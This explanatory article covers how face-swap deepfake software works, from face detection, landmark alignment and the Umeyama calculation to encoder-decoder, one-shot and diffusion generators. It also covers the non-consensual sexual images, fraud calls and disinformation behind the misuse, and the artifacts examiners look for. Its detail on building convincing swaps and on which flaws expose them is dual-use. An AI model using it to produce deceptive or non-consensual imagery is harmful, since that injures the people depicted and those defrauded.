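# Face-swap deepfakes: how the software works, how it is misused and how to counter it

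## What a face swap is

A face swap replaces the face in a photograph or video with another person's face, while the pose, expression and scene stay as they were. The source is the person whose face is inserted, and the target is the photograph or video that it is inserted into. The word "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", came into use in late 2017 for videos of this kind and now also covers many other kinds of synthetic media.

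Suppose a film crew has a clip of a lead actor and a clip of a stunt double, and wants to put the lead's face on the double. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the open-source program of the same name does this. A detector first finds the face in every frame of both clips. In the next step, alignment, the program locates landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, and rotates, scales and shifts the face until its landmarks match a standard template. It then separates the face from any hair, glasses or fingers in front of it and produces a mask, which sets how much of the new face will replace the old picture at each pixel. Next, the program trains on the cropped faces of both people until it can draw the lead's face with the double's expressions. The two actors do not need to have made the same expressions in their clips.

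For each frame of the doorway clip, the program now generates the lead's face and reverses the alignment to place it at the position and angle of the double's face. It then adjusts the new face's colour to match the double's skin, blends its edges into the frame and sharpens it. The finished frame shows the lead's features, but the hair, neck, hands and doorway still come from the double's clip. The sound does too, because a face swap changes only the picture.

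### Networks, encoders and embeddings

The program draws the new face with a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes the results on. In a face swap, the network takes in the pixels of one picture as numbers and produces the pixels of another. Training sets the weights over many rounds. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) explains that a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the wanted result, and an optimisation routine then changes each weight a little to reduce that error.

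Many face-swapping networks have an encoder, which condenses a picture of a face into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which builds a picture from that list. The first deepfake software joined one encoder to two decoders, one for each person. Because both people's faces pass through the same encoder, the list comes to hold what they have in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder adds one person's looks. To make the swap, the software passes a target frame x_t through the shared encoder E and then through the source person's decoder D_s, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write as D_s(E(x_t)) in their survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*. The software has to be retrained for every new pair of people.

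An identity embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a face-recognition network, that is similar for different pictures of the same person. A generator already trained on many faces can take the source's embedding as an extra input and draw that person without new training. This makes possible the one-shot swap, which needs only one photograph of the source.

### Other things called deepfakes

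Several other techniques share the name, and they leave different parts of a recording genuine.

| Technique | What the software changes | What can remain genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Whose face appears | Body, movement, expression, scene and sound |
| Reenactment, including lip-sync | How a person's own face moves or speaks | Whose face it is, and the scene |
| Fully synthetic video | The whole picture | Nothing in the picture, though it may imitate a real person |
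| Voice cloning | The voice | Any picture that goes with it |
| "Nudifying" software | Clothing, which it replaces with an invented nude body | The face and the setting |

A sexual face swap puts a person's face onto someone else's real body, whereas a nudifying app keeps the person's own face and generates a fake body. Apps that could "strip" any photographed woman appeared about a year after the first sexual face swaps, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Voice cloning needs no picture. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is a deepfake and what are the different types?* (2024) describes a face-swap scam in China, in which a video call persuaded someone to hand over more than $600,000, and a faked audio clip of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka that circulated two days before the 2023 election. One recording can also combine techniques, for example a lip-synced video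 with a cloned voice.

Even careful people classify these cases differently. Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023), a guide from the British fact-checking charity, lists the parody videos of a young Tom Cruise as "puppet master" deepfakes, its term for animating a whole head. It later explains that the videos overlay the actor's face on a lookalike, which makes them face swaps. Research papers also differ in how they use the word "source". In work on face swapping it normally means the person whose face is inserted, but in work on reenactment it can mean either the performer whose movements drive the result or the person whose face the software animates.

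Confusing face swaps with deepfakes in general is most misleading when someone quotes a number. In February 2026 the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* gave an estimate of 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, and defined deepfakes as fake images, videos and audio. That definition includes cloned voices and nudified photographs, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the 8 million were face swaps. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo attributes the two figures to a cybersecurity firm, along with annual growth "nearing 900%". That rate doesn't match the figures, because a sixteenfold rise over two years is an average of fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth.

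Academic usage is narrower. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 peer-reviewed papers. They found an explicit or implied definition in 659, and 628 of those (95.3%) included the transfer of one person's identity onto another. Only 39 covered wholly invented people. Their transfer category is somewhat wider than face swapping because it includes copied features such as tone of voice. In *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) use "deepfake video" only for face-swapped video. So an error rate from a study like theirs may have little relevance to the eight million items in the government's count.

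### How the software developed

Face swapping is older than deep learning. In 2004 Blanz and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional model to a face in one photograph and rendered it into another, although Li and colleagues note that a person still had to mark the landmarks and hairline by hand. *Face Swapping* (Bitouk, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) automated the process with a large library of faces from public internet photographs. The system ranked candidate faces and put the best ones into the picture. It was proposed for hiding people's identities and improving group photographs. According to *On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* (Nirkin, Masi and colleagues, 2017), privacy was the original motive for much of this research, since a swapped face could replace blurring or pixelation.

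Many early systems needed two faces that already resembled each other in pose, skin tone and expression. Nirkin and colleagues dropped that restriction and swapped faces between arbitrary photographs. When they tested the results with face-recognition software, they found that the better a swap between two different people blended in, the less recognisable the source became, because the face had to change to suit its new surroundings.

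In *Video Face Replacement* (2011), Dale, Sunkavalli and colleagues replaced a face in one ordinary single-camera video with a face from another. They tracked both faces with a 3D model, warped one onto the other, adjusted its timing and computed a seam that stayed steady from frame to frame. The new face still came from recorded footage, so the source person had to have given a comparable performance on camera. An encoder-decoder network can generate expressions for which no matching footage exists.

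That ability reached the public through pornography. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting videos that put the faces of famous actresses onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (2017) brought them to wide notice on 11 December. According to Pu and colleagues, the user had worked with publicly available pictures and a free machine-learning library. The open-source program Faceswap, with its shared encoder and two decoders, appeared the same year. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of Reddit's deepfake forums had produced FakeApp, which let people with little technical skill use the method. DeepFaceLab, an offshoot of Faceswap, followed in 2018.

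Pu and colleagues collected 1,869 face-swapped videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in early 2020. They could identify the tool behind 241 of the 1,062 YouTube videos, and 94.2% of those were made with DeepFaceLab. This is good evidence that DeepFaceLab was popular among hobbyists who credit their software, but weak evidence about abuse, because the collection left out pornography and most of the YouTube videos' makers named no tool.

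All 807 of the Bilibili videos came from Zao, a phone app that placed a user's face into film and television scenes from a single photograph. Researchers were also moving away from software that had to be trained for each person. *Why Fake?* (2026) marks the change with SimSwap, a 2020 model that could swap people who had not appeared in its training. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that an unofficial version of FaceShifter, another one-photograph method, took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, just short of live speed. The swaps looked worse at higher resolutions. Other software works directly on a webcam stream, and *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fakes for testing detectors, includes swaps from one such program.

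Most of these one-photograph tools use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator against a second network that sorts generated pictures from real ones. They usually treat each video frame as a separate photograph, so the face can flicker and the likeness can drift as the head moves. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left, can avoid these problems when they are built for video, because they then process many frames together. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, January 2026) built a face swap on such a video model. *VFace* (February 2026) instead adapted existing diffusion models for still pictures to video without retraining them.

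Computing time had kept video diffusion models from swapping faces live. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured DreamID-V at about 1.3 frames a second. Their own system, released in October 2026, generates only the region around the face and relies on a short stretch of preceding video. It reaches 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. Live swapping was already several years old, but their system added the steadier picture of a video diffusion model at close to the frame rate of an ordinary call.

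### Legitimate uses, and judging a recording

Luo and colleagues name film production, AI-generated drama and live streaming as the main applications of their system. Putting an actor's face on a stunt double is a routine use in film. People also use face swaps for satire. Mirsky and Lee mention online communities that put Nicolas Cage's face into music videos, and Full Fact points to a clip of Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence.

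Protecting witnesses is the use closest to the early research. *Welcome to Chechnya*, an HBO film about the persecution of gay people in the Russian republic, disguised its interviewees with machine learning and face replacement. It became the first documentary on the Oscar shortlist for visual effects, according to VFX Voice's *Unveiling the truth about the LGBTQ purge in Welcome to Chechnya*. The BBC has also swapped interviewees' faces where it would once have blurred them. It reasoned that viewers tend to see a blurred or pixelated person with some bias, and that it had to tell them the faces were synthetic, according to Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*. But Netflix drew sharp criticism in February 2026 for replacing witnesses in *The Investigation of Lucy Letby* with AI-generated figures, which some viewers found eerie, according to IBTimes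 UK's *Netflix's Lucy Letby Doc Sparks Outrage Over AI Usage*.

A bank's fraud team, a newsroom or a court judging a suspect recording has to ask whether the face was swapped, where the file came from, who is harmed and what can be done. Answering one of these questions seldom settles the others. The BBC's interviewees have swapped faces, but the swap protects them and the broadcaster disclosed it. The Chinese video-call scam harmed both the person who paid and, in a different way, the friend whose face the caller used, and proving that the face was synthetic would not by itself bring the money back. Correctly identifying a sexual image as fake leaves much of the harm in place, because the person depicted never agreed to it and it can humiliate her even among people who know how it was made. The performer whose body appears in the target footage may not have agreed either. A video with no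 swapped face can still deceive people if someone posts it with the wrong date or place.

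## Finding the face and lining it up

Detection and alignment determine where the new face sits in every frame of a swap. DeepFaceLab looks for landmarks only inside the detector's box and aligns the face from those landmarks, so a badly placed box can cause a crooked chin. When Nirkin and colleagues examined failed swaps from their own system, misplaced landmarks were the most common cause, ahead of mismatched resolution and skin colour.

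### Finding the face

Petrov and colleagues made a network called S3FD the default face detector in DeepFaceLab. *S³FD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) starts from a fixed set of candidate boxes, called anchors, spaced regularly across the picture. A 640-by-640-pixel picture has 34,125 anchors, in six sizes from 16 to 512 pixels across. For each anchor, the network calculates how strongly the contents resemble a face and how strongly they resemble background, then converts the two scores into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the box contains a face. It also calculates four numbers used to move and resize the box to fit the face more closely.

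More than 99.8% of the candidate boxes contain only background, and one real face usually produces several overlapping boxes. The software first drops the boxes with low confidence. It then works down from the most confident box, deleting any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Zhang and colleagues used a very low confidence threshold of 0.05 in their tests and kept up to 200 boxes per picture. A program that has to act on the result needs a higher threshold, because a low one may let it mistake a patterned curtain for a face, but too high a threshold makes it miss faint faces. The confidence score doesn't indicate whose face is in the box, so the program needs another way to pick the right person in a shot of two people.

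Small faces are hard to detect because a detection network reduces the picture's resolution as it works. In older designs, one cell of the network's internal grid covered a patch 8 or 16 pixels wide, so a face 16 pixels across filled only one or two cells. S3FD adds a finer layer with 4-pixel cells. Zhang and colleagues tested it on WIDER FACE, a public collection of photographs with about 394,000 labelled faces. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the faces and reports few false ones. S3FD scored 93.7% on the easy pictures, where the faces are mostly large, and 85.2% on the hard ones, where they are mostly small. Without the finer layer, the hard score fell by 24.7 percentage points. However, the layer's tiny candidate boxes make up three quarters of the total and cause most of the false alarms.

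RetinaFace can replace S3FD in DeepFaceLab. In *RetinaFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019) trained it to produce a confidence score, a box, five landmarks (the eye centres, nose tip and mouth corners) and a rough 3D surface for each candidate face. It scored 96.9% on the easy pictures and 91.8% on the hard ones. A version small enough for a phone, at 1 megabyte instead of 262, scored 78.2% on the hard pictures.

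These scores are several years old and come largely from crowded scenes. Most face swaps show one large face near the camera, where detectors do best. But in video, the detector has to succeed in every frame. At 25 frames a second, a detector that fails on 1% of frames misses 15 a minute, probably in clusters when the person turns away or raises a hand.

A detector may draw a box around a turned or covered face even when the landmarks inside it are impossible to place. Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 faces from the WIDER FACE dataset by how easily a person could mark landmarks on them. An observer could recognise 94,095 of them, almost half, only from context. On the faces that people could mark, RetinaFace's five landmarks were off by more than 10% of the face's size in 9.37% of cases, compared with 26.31% for an older detector. Its 3D surface also failed on some heavily covered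 faces.

### Placing the landmarks

Five points are enough for a rough alignment, but DeepFaceLab runs a separate landmark network. For faces in ordinary poses it uses 2DFAN, a row of four hourglass-shaped networks introduced in *How far are we from solving the 2D & 3D Face Alignment problem?* (Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2017). Each hourglass shrinks the picture until one cell covers much of the face, then enlarges it, combining the face's general layout with fine detail.

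The network outputs 68 heatmaps, one for each landmark. The value at each pixel shows how well that pixel fits the landmark, such as the outer corner of the left eye. *Atypical Facial Landmark Localisation with Stacked Hourglass Networks* (2019) explains that the network is trained to reproduce, for each landmark, a soft round spot centred on the true point. The software then takes the peak of each heatmap as the landmark's position. A clearly visible eye corner gives a compact spot, but if hair covers the corner, the spot may be broad or split in two, and its peak can jump several pixels between frames that look almost the same.

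Bulat and Tzimiropoulos tested the network on 7,200 photographs, mostly of faces seen nearly from the front, and counted only 18 failures. They defined a failure as an average error above 7% of the face's size, which is 14 pixels on a face 200 pixels across. The result is good evidence that the network rarely loses a face altogether, but almost no evidence about whether the points it marks wobble by two or three pixels from one frame to the next, which viewers of a video can notice.

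They also used a sister network, 3D-FAN, to measure how errors in the detector's box affect the landmarks. With a perfect box and a head turned by less than 30 degrees, the network scored 74.5% on a scale where higher means smaller landmark errors. A 10% error in the box made little difference (73.5%), but a 30% error lowered the score to 63.8%.

Turned heads cause a problem that better training on ordinary landmarks doesn't solve. People who mark landmarks on a photograph can mark only what they can see, so on a turned head they place the "jaw" points along the visible edge of the face. As the head turns, that edge moves across the cheek, and the same numbered landmark marks a different piece of skin. Bulat and Tzimiropoulos say these landmarks "lose correspondence". One of their test collections uses a separate set of 39 points for profiles instead of the 68.

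For large angles, DeepFaceLab therefore switches to PRNet, which works with a 3D surface. *Joint 3D Face Reconstruction and Dense Alignment with Position Map Regression Network* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes this network, which is trained to turn a photograph of a face into a map of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell stands for a fixed place on the face, such as the tip of the nose, and holds three numbers: how far across the picture that place lies, how far down, and how deep. PRNet predicts the whole surface in one pass, whereas earlier methods adjusted a standard 3D head step by step until it matched the photograph. The software gets the 68 landmarks by reading 68 fixed cells.

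The map includes the side of the face that the camera can't see. Those positions are predictions based on other faces and can't be checked against the frame. PRNet's average landmark error was 2.75% of the face's size for heads turned up to 30 degrees, 3.51% between 30 and 60, and 4.61% between 60 and 90. On a 200-pixel face, that is a rise from 5.5 pixels to about 9. Some of the rise may come from errors in the test collection's reference landmarks. Feng and colleagues and Bulat and Tzimiropoulos both found some that were less accurate than their own networks' output.

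Petrov and colleagues write that "facial landmarks are the key to maintaining stability over time". They say they learned this from many failed experiments and give no measurements, but the design of DeepFaceLab supports the claim. The software draws the new face separately for each frame, and the alignment keeps that face in place on the head from one frame to the next. DeepFaceLab calculates the alignment from the landmarks alone, so the whole face shakes if the landmarks do.

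### Calculating the alignment

Call the landmarks found in the frame x_1, x_2 and so on up to x_n, and the matching template points y_1 to y_n. The software looks for a scale s, a rotation R and a shift t that make this sum as small as possible:

sum over all landmarks of |y_i − (sRx_i + t)|²

The expression in brackets is the position of landmark i after the software rotates, resizes and shifts it, and the vertical bars give its distance from the template point. The transformation uses the same scale in both directions, so it can't squash or slant the face. Squaring the distances gives large errors extra weight, so one landmark that misses by 10 pixels adds as much to the sum as a hundred that miss by 1 pixel.

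Umeyama published a direct solution in 1991, so the software doesn't need to search by trial and error. In *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm*, Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall (2019) prove for rotations and shifts that the best fit always puts the centre (the average position) of one set of points on the centre of the other, because sliding any other fit into that position reduces the error. The same holds with a scale factor, so if the two centres are μ_x and μ_y, the shift is t = μ_y − sRμ_x.

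With every point measured from its own centre, the average squared error becomes

σ_y² − 2s·tr(RᵀC) + s²σ_x²

Here σ_x² and σ_y² are the average squared distances of the two sets of points from their centres. C is a small matrix that records how the two sets vary together. The symbol ᵀ flips a matrix across its diagonal, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Only the middle term contains the rotation, so the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀC) largest. A standard operation called singular value decomposition finds it by splitting C into UDVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and D holds the amounts of stretching. The solution is then

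R = USVᵀ, s = tr(DS) / σ_x², t = μ_y − sRμ_x

Suppose the landmark network finds the eyes at (300,200) and (380,260), counting pixels from the top left corner, and the template has them at (103,100) and (153,100). The eyes are 100 pixels apart in the frame and 50 in the template, and the line between them in the frame slopes down to the right.

| Symbol | What it does | Value here |
|---|---|---|
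| μ_x, μ_y | Centres of the detected and template points | (340,230) and (128,100) |
| σ_x² | Spread of the detected points around their centre | 2,500 |
| C | Average of each template offset multiplied by the matching detected offset | Rows (1000, 750) and (0, 0) |
| D | Amounts of stretching in C | 1,250 and 0 |
| U, V | Directions of that stretching in the template and the frame | No turn, and a turn of 36.87° |
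| S | Prevents a mirror image | No change needed |
| R | Turns the face upright | Rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), a turn of 36.87° |
| s | Resizes the face | 1,250 / 2,500 = 0.5 |
| t | Moves the face into place | (−77, 110) |

For the first eye, R takes (300,200) to (360,−20), halving gives (180,−10), and adding the shift gives the intended position, (103,100). The same steps take the second eye to (153,100). The software later reverses the transformation to put the generated face back in the frame.

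S is normally the identity matrix, which has no effect. If U and V together would mirror the face, the last entry of S becomes −1 and cancels the reflection. Umeyama added S because two earlier solutions sometimes returned a mirror image when the points were badly corrupted. Aligning a face by the eyes alone always carries this risk, because a face reflected across the line through the eyes still fits both points perfectly.

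The scale is worth checking when comparing an alignment program with the formula. The online tutorial *Aligning point patterns with Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm* divides the spread of the template points by tr(DS). This gives the right scale when the points match exactly, as in its example, but too large a scale when they don't.

### How a small error spreads

If the network places the second eye 4 pixels off, at right angles to the line between the eyes, the calculation still finds a perfect match, because two points determine the fit completely. With the eyes 100 pixels apart, this error turns the face about 2.3 degrees around the first eye, which moves a point on the chin 150 pixels from that eye by about 6 pixels. If the error lies along the eye line instead, the face changes size by about 4%, and the point on the chin again moves about 6 pixels.

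The network that draws the face determines how much of this error reaches the finished video. If it copies the tilt in the crooked crop, the inverse transformation cancels the error. If it draws the face in the upright position it learned from its training pictures, the full 6-pixel error shows.

More landmarks make the fit steadier. Horn (1987) explained in *Absolute Orientation*, a paper on matching 3D measurements, that because measurements are inexact, using more points than the minimum improves accuracy. A sideways error in one landmark turns the face by an angle, in radians, of roughly the error times the landmark's distance from the centre, divided by the sum of all the landmarks' squared distances from the centre. For the two eyes this is 4 × 50 / 5,000, or 0.04, which is the 2.3 degrees above. With 68 landmarks that typically lie 60 pixels from the centre, the sum rises from 5,000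 to about 245,000, and the same error turns the face by less than 0.05 degrees.

Averaging over many landmarks works well when their errors are independent of each other, but many errors are not. A hand across the mouth can displace a dozen landmarks in the same direction. When someone opens their mouth wide, the jaw points move down and the fit partly treats the change as a bigger face. *Unposed 3DGS Reconstruction with Probabilistic Procrustes Mapping* (2025), which uses Umeyama's solution to join 3D maps of scenes, warns that inaccurate points often lead to a systematic bias. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, aligned faces using only the eyes and nose, which move less than the jaw in speech. With only those three points, however, there is little or nothing to average.

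Averaging landmark positions over time reduces errors that change from frame to frame. DeepFaceLab can smooth each landmark across neighbouring frames, but only within a single shot, because positions on either side of a cut are unrelated. Averaging over five frames reduces a 4-pixel error in one of them to 0.8 pixels, but it also distorts real movement. If the software averages the current frame with the four before it, and the head moves 10 pixels a frame, the landmarks trail 20 pixels behind. With recorded footage, the software can average frames on both sides of the current one, which removes the lag when the head moves at a steady speed but still makes a quick nod look smaller than it was. A live swap can use later frames only by delaying the picture.

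### What an examiner may see

Jitter is a small, rapid trembling of the face on an otherwise steady head. Dolhansky and colleagues, who produced more than 100,000 face-swapped clips for Facebook, found that consistent alignment reduced jitter, which they call "usually a telltale sign" of a deepfake. This is a judgement from their experience of making swaps, not a measured error rate. Comparing the face with parts the software left alone, such as the ears, hairline and collar, helps to identify jitter, because a shaking camera moves all of them together while a landmark error moves only the face. Some automatic detectors check for inconsistencies of this kind. Video filters that add make-up or a dog's nose also have to follow the face, so they can tremble in a recording of a genuine face.

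The face can also slide slowly on the head. The eyes and mouth drift towards one ear, or lag behind when the head turns, and then settle back into place. Sliding probably comes from errors that persist across frames, such as the lag from heavy smoothing or a group of jaw landmarks that drifts across the cheek. Random errors rarely cause it because they change direction from frame to frame. Switching landmark methods in the middle of a turn could instead produce a single jump.

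Sometimes the original face reappears for a few frames. If the detector finds no face, or the landmarks are unusable, the program may leave the target frame unchanged. This is most likely when a hand crosses the face, the head turns far to one side, or fast movement blurs the picture. Stepping through those moments one frame at a time can reveal a different nose or different eyebrows. These frames are more useful to an examiner than jitter, because few innocent faults replace one person's features with another's, and the frames may show who was in front of the camera.

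In a profile view, half the landmarks are out of sight, so the software has to predict their positions and makes larger errors than in a front view. The nose or the far eye may sit slightly off the outline of the head, or the face may flicker as the landmarks change. Dolhansky and colleagues name extreme poses and glasses as the weak points of encoder-decoder swaps like DeepFaceLab's. But FSGAN, another method in their collection, handled extreme head poses well, so a clean profile does not prove that the face is genuine.

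## Generating the replacement face

Once the software has an upright crop of the face from every frame, it has to draw the source's face with the pose, expression and lighting of each crop. It usually has no photograph of the source that matches all three. Encoder-decoder programs, one-shot models and diffusion models each handle this problem differently.

### One encoder and two decoders

In each round of training, the encoder E condenses a crop of the source into a short list of numbers, the code, and the source's decoder D_s tries to rebuild the crop from it. E also condenses a crop from the target, which a second decoder, D_t, tries to rebuild. Mirsky and Lee describe the two aims, which amount to

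D_s(E(x_s)) ≈ x_s and D_t(E(x_t)) ≈ x_t

The swap itself, D_s(E(x_t)), comes only after training.

Expression can pass from one person to the other because the short code mainly needs to hold what changes from picture to picture, such as an open mouth or a turned head. D_s draws only one person, so its weights can store the shape of her nose and the colour of her eyes. Since one encoder processes both people, an open mouth tends to produce similar numbers for either of them, and D_s turns those numbers into the source's open mouth. With two separate encoders, the same expression could produce unrelated numbers, and D_s might then draw a closed mouth.

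But the two aims do not guarantee a clean separation. Some of the target person's features can remain in the code and appear in the swap, a fault called identity leakage. According to Mirsky and Lee, one related program reduces this leakage by converting a face to the other person and back, then penalising any difference from the original. D_s is also best at drawing faces like those in its training pictures, so it may draw a wide laugh badly if the source never laughs in them.

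DeepFaceLab has two versions of this design. In DF, both people share the encoder and an intermediate network after it, and each has a separate decoder. Petrov and colleagues found that DF carries over too little of the target's lighting. In LIAE, both people share the decoder too, and two intermediate networks separate them. InterAB processes both people's faces, while InterB processes only the target's. The decoder receives a code in two halves:

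| Face to draw | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Source, in training | InterAB's code for the source | The same code again |
| Target, in training | InterAB's code for the target | InterB's code for the target |
| The swap | InterAB's code for the target | The same code again |

The decoder has learned to draw the source when InterAB's code is repeated. Because the decoder is shared, it has also been trained on the target's own frames, which probably helps with lighting. In Petrov and colleagues' tests, LIAE had an average pose error of 0.91, against 1.12 for DF, but the errors for both varied by about 1 around those averages.

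### What the losses reward

DeepFaceLab normally combines two losses to compare each rebuilt face with the original crop. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between matching pixels. Structural dissimilarity (DSSIM) compares small patches a and b:

SSIM = (2μ_aμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² measures its contrast, and σ_ab is high when the light and dark parts of the two patches coincide. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical patches have a DSSIM of 0. Petrov and colleagues combine the two losses because DSSIM produces a general face sooner and MSE makes it clearer. The program can also give errors around the eyes more weight than errors on the cheeks.

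Smooth skin gives a lower average squared error when the network can't determine where a small detail belongs. Suppose a pore of brightness 60 is equally likely to be in any of four pixels, and the surrounding skin has brightness 100. Drawing the pore in a random pixel gives an average total squared error of 2,400, because three guesses in four are wrong. Painting all four pixels 90 gives 1,200. DSSIM doesn't solve the problem, because a misplaced pore doesn't match the original pattern either.

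Petrov and colleagues noticed this smoothing, which left out moles and wrinkles, in almost all the leading swaps of the time. DeepFaceLab can add an adversarial loss from a second network, as in a GAN. This restored the moles and wrinkles, but in an enlarged version of DF it raised the pose error from 1.06 to 1.33. Adding another loss that pushes the two people's codes closer together then reduced the error to 0.99.

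### DeepFaceLab's own test

Petrov and colleagues compared DeepFaceLab with Faceswap and the 2017 method of Nirkin and colleagues. They took 100 frames from each of the first 500 videos in FaceForensics++, a public collection of real and manipulated face videos. They used a light version of DeepFaceLab that generates faces of only 96 by 96 pixels, and limited training to about three hours on average, because the collection's own swaps came from low-resolution, poorly trained models.

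| Measure | DeepFaceLab | Faceswap | Nirkin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose error (lower is better) | 1.12 | 4.75 | 6.01 |
| Landmark error (lower is better) | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Identity distance (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Structural similarity to the target (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The pose error is the difference between the head angles that a network estimates in the target frame and in the swap. DeepFaceLab had a much lower pose error than both older methods. Petrov and colleagues say that it also preserves expression better, but that holds only against Faceswap. They measured expression by landmark error, and the Nirkin method's error was less than half of DeepFaceLab's.

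Landmark error is a doubtful measure of expression. *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019) does not use it because landmarks depend partly on the person's identity. If the source has a wider mouth than the person in the target, a correct swap should move the corners of the mouth. A low landmark error can therefore mean that a method preserved the expression well or that it changed the face too little.

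The pose figures also depend on the test. Li, Bao and colleagues tested the same two older methods on FaceForensics++ with a different pose estimator and found errors of 4.14 for Faceswap and 3.29 for the Nirkin method, reversing their order. DeepFaceLab's lead is large, but its error of 1.12 can't be compared with figures from other papers.

The identity scores are less impressive. Petrov and colleagues used dlib, a software library that usually treats two pictures as the same person when the distance between them is below 0.6. If their scores are on that scale, the average DeepFaceLab swap narrowly failed to pass as the source. But the swaps came from a small model trained for three hours, which is far from the best the program can do.

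### Steering a generator with one photograph

*FSGAN* (Nirkin, Keller and Hassner, 2019) swaps faces without training on either person. According to the paper, methods trained for particular people typically need thousands of face images. FSGAN's first network uses a photograph of the source and the target's facial landmarks to redraw the source in the target's pose, turning the head in several small steps if the angle is large. A second network fills in parts of the face that the photograph doesn't show, and a third blends the result into the frame. If more pictures of the source are available, FSGAN can combine the views closest to the required angle.

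FaceShifter uses an identity embedding of the source photograph instead, and an encoder turns the target into eight sets of maps, from coarse to fine. The maps record where things are, which matters for pose, lighting and background. The generator then builds the face from coarse to fine. At each level it rescales its working values to a standard range, which gives h, and calculates two versions of each value:

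I = γ_id·h + β_id

A = γ_att·h + β_att

The embedding sets γ_id and β_id, which produce the source version, I. The target's maps set γ_att and β_att, which produce the target version, A. The generator mixes the two as (1 − M)·A + M·I, calculating a value of M between 0 and 1 for each position. For example, if I is 3.5 and A is 2, M might be 0.8 near an eye, giving 3.2, mostly from the source. In the background, M might be 0.1, giving 2.15, mostly from the target. Li, Bao and colleagues found that at the middle levels M was high mainly around the eyes, mouth and outline of the face.

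Four losses train the generator. An adversarial loss rewards realism, and an attribute loss penalises differences between the target's maps and the maps of the swap. The identity loss is

L_id = 1 − cos(z_swap, z_source)

where z is an embedding and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The fourth loss compares pixels directly, but only when the source and target are the same photograph, as in 20% of the training examples. For two different people there is no correct picture to compare with.

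SimSwap also injects the source's identity by rescaling the generator's working values. According to *Facke* (2022), a survey of generative models for face swapping, SimSwap preserves the target's expression and pose by comparing the swap with the target during training. It passes both through the adversarial network and compares their values in only the last few layers. Comparing the early layers as well would make the swap copy the target's fine texture, and with it some of the target's identity. Later one-shot models follow the same basic design, according to *NullSwap* (2025).

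Once trained, such a model can run on very little computing power. *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) describes a system that uses the source's embedding to set the about 0.5 million weights of a small network. That network can then put the source's face into any photograph or video.

### Likeness against fidelity

Li, Bao and colleagues tested how well each method preserved the source's identity, using 10,000 swapped faces per method. For each face, they searched the original FaceForensics++ frames for the closest match and checked whether it came from the source's video. They used a different face-recognition network from the one in FaceShifter, so that its generator couldn't score well just by being fitted to the quirks of the network used to train it.

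FaceShifter's swaps matched the right person 97.38% of the time, compared with 81.96% for Faceswap. An older, graphics-based method had the lowest pose error (2.51, against 2.96 for FaceShifter) but matched the right person only 54.19% of the time. A program that returned the target unchanged would have no pose error, but it wouldn't have swapped the face, so a pose or expression score is informative only alongside an identity score.

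The researchers also asked 100 people to choose among still pictures from four methods. They picked FaceShifter's as the most realistic in 82.9% of cases, but as the most similar to the source in only 52.9%. The similarity figure is well above the 25% expected by chance, but a much weaker result than the nearly perfect score from face recognition.

### Diffusion models for video

To train a diffusion model, the software mixes a compressed version of a video with random noise, and the network learns to recover the video. In the form that Luo and colleagues describe, the mixture is

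x = (1 − σ)·video + σ·noise

where σ is the share of noise. The network predicts v = video − noise, and adding σv to x gives back the clean video. To generate a swap, the software applies such predictions in several small steps.

This kind of training needs a correct answer, but nobody has real footage of one person giving another person's performance. Guo and colleagues therefore made artificial pairs of videos for DreamID-V. They took a real video of person A and used an image face swapper to put person B's face on the first and last frames. They adjusted A's facial landmarks to B's face shape to keep A's proportions out of the result. A video generator then filled in the frames between, following A's movements. They could then train DreamID-V to put A back into the artificial video, with the real video as the correct answer.

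DreamID-V receives three kinds of information about the swap, each by a different route:

- Background and lighting come from the target video, which the software lines up with the noisy video position by position. An enlarged mask marks the face.
- Pose comes through an extra attention calculation. Attention updates each part of the video with a weighted mixture of information from elsewhere, and this extra calculation adds information from the target's movements.
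- Identity comes from an encoding of the source photograph, which the software adds to the sequence of video patches so that every part of every frame can use it.

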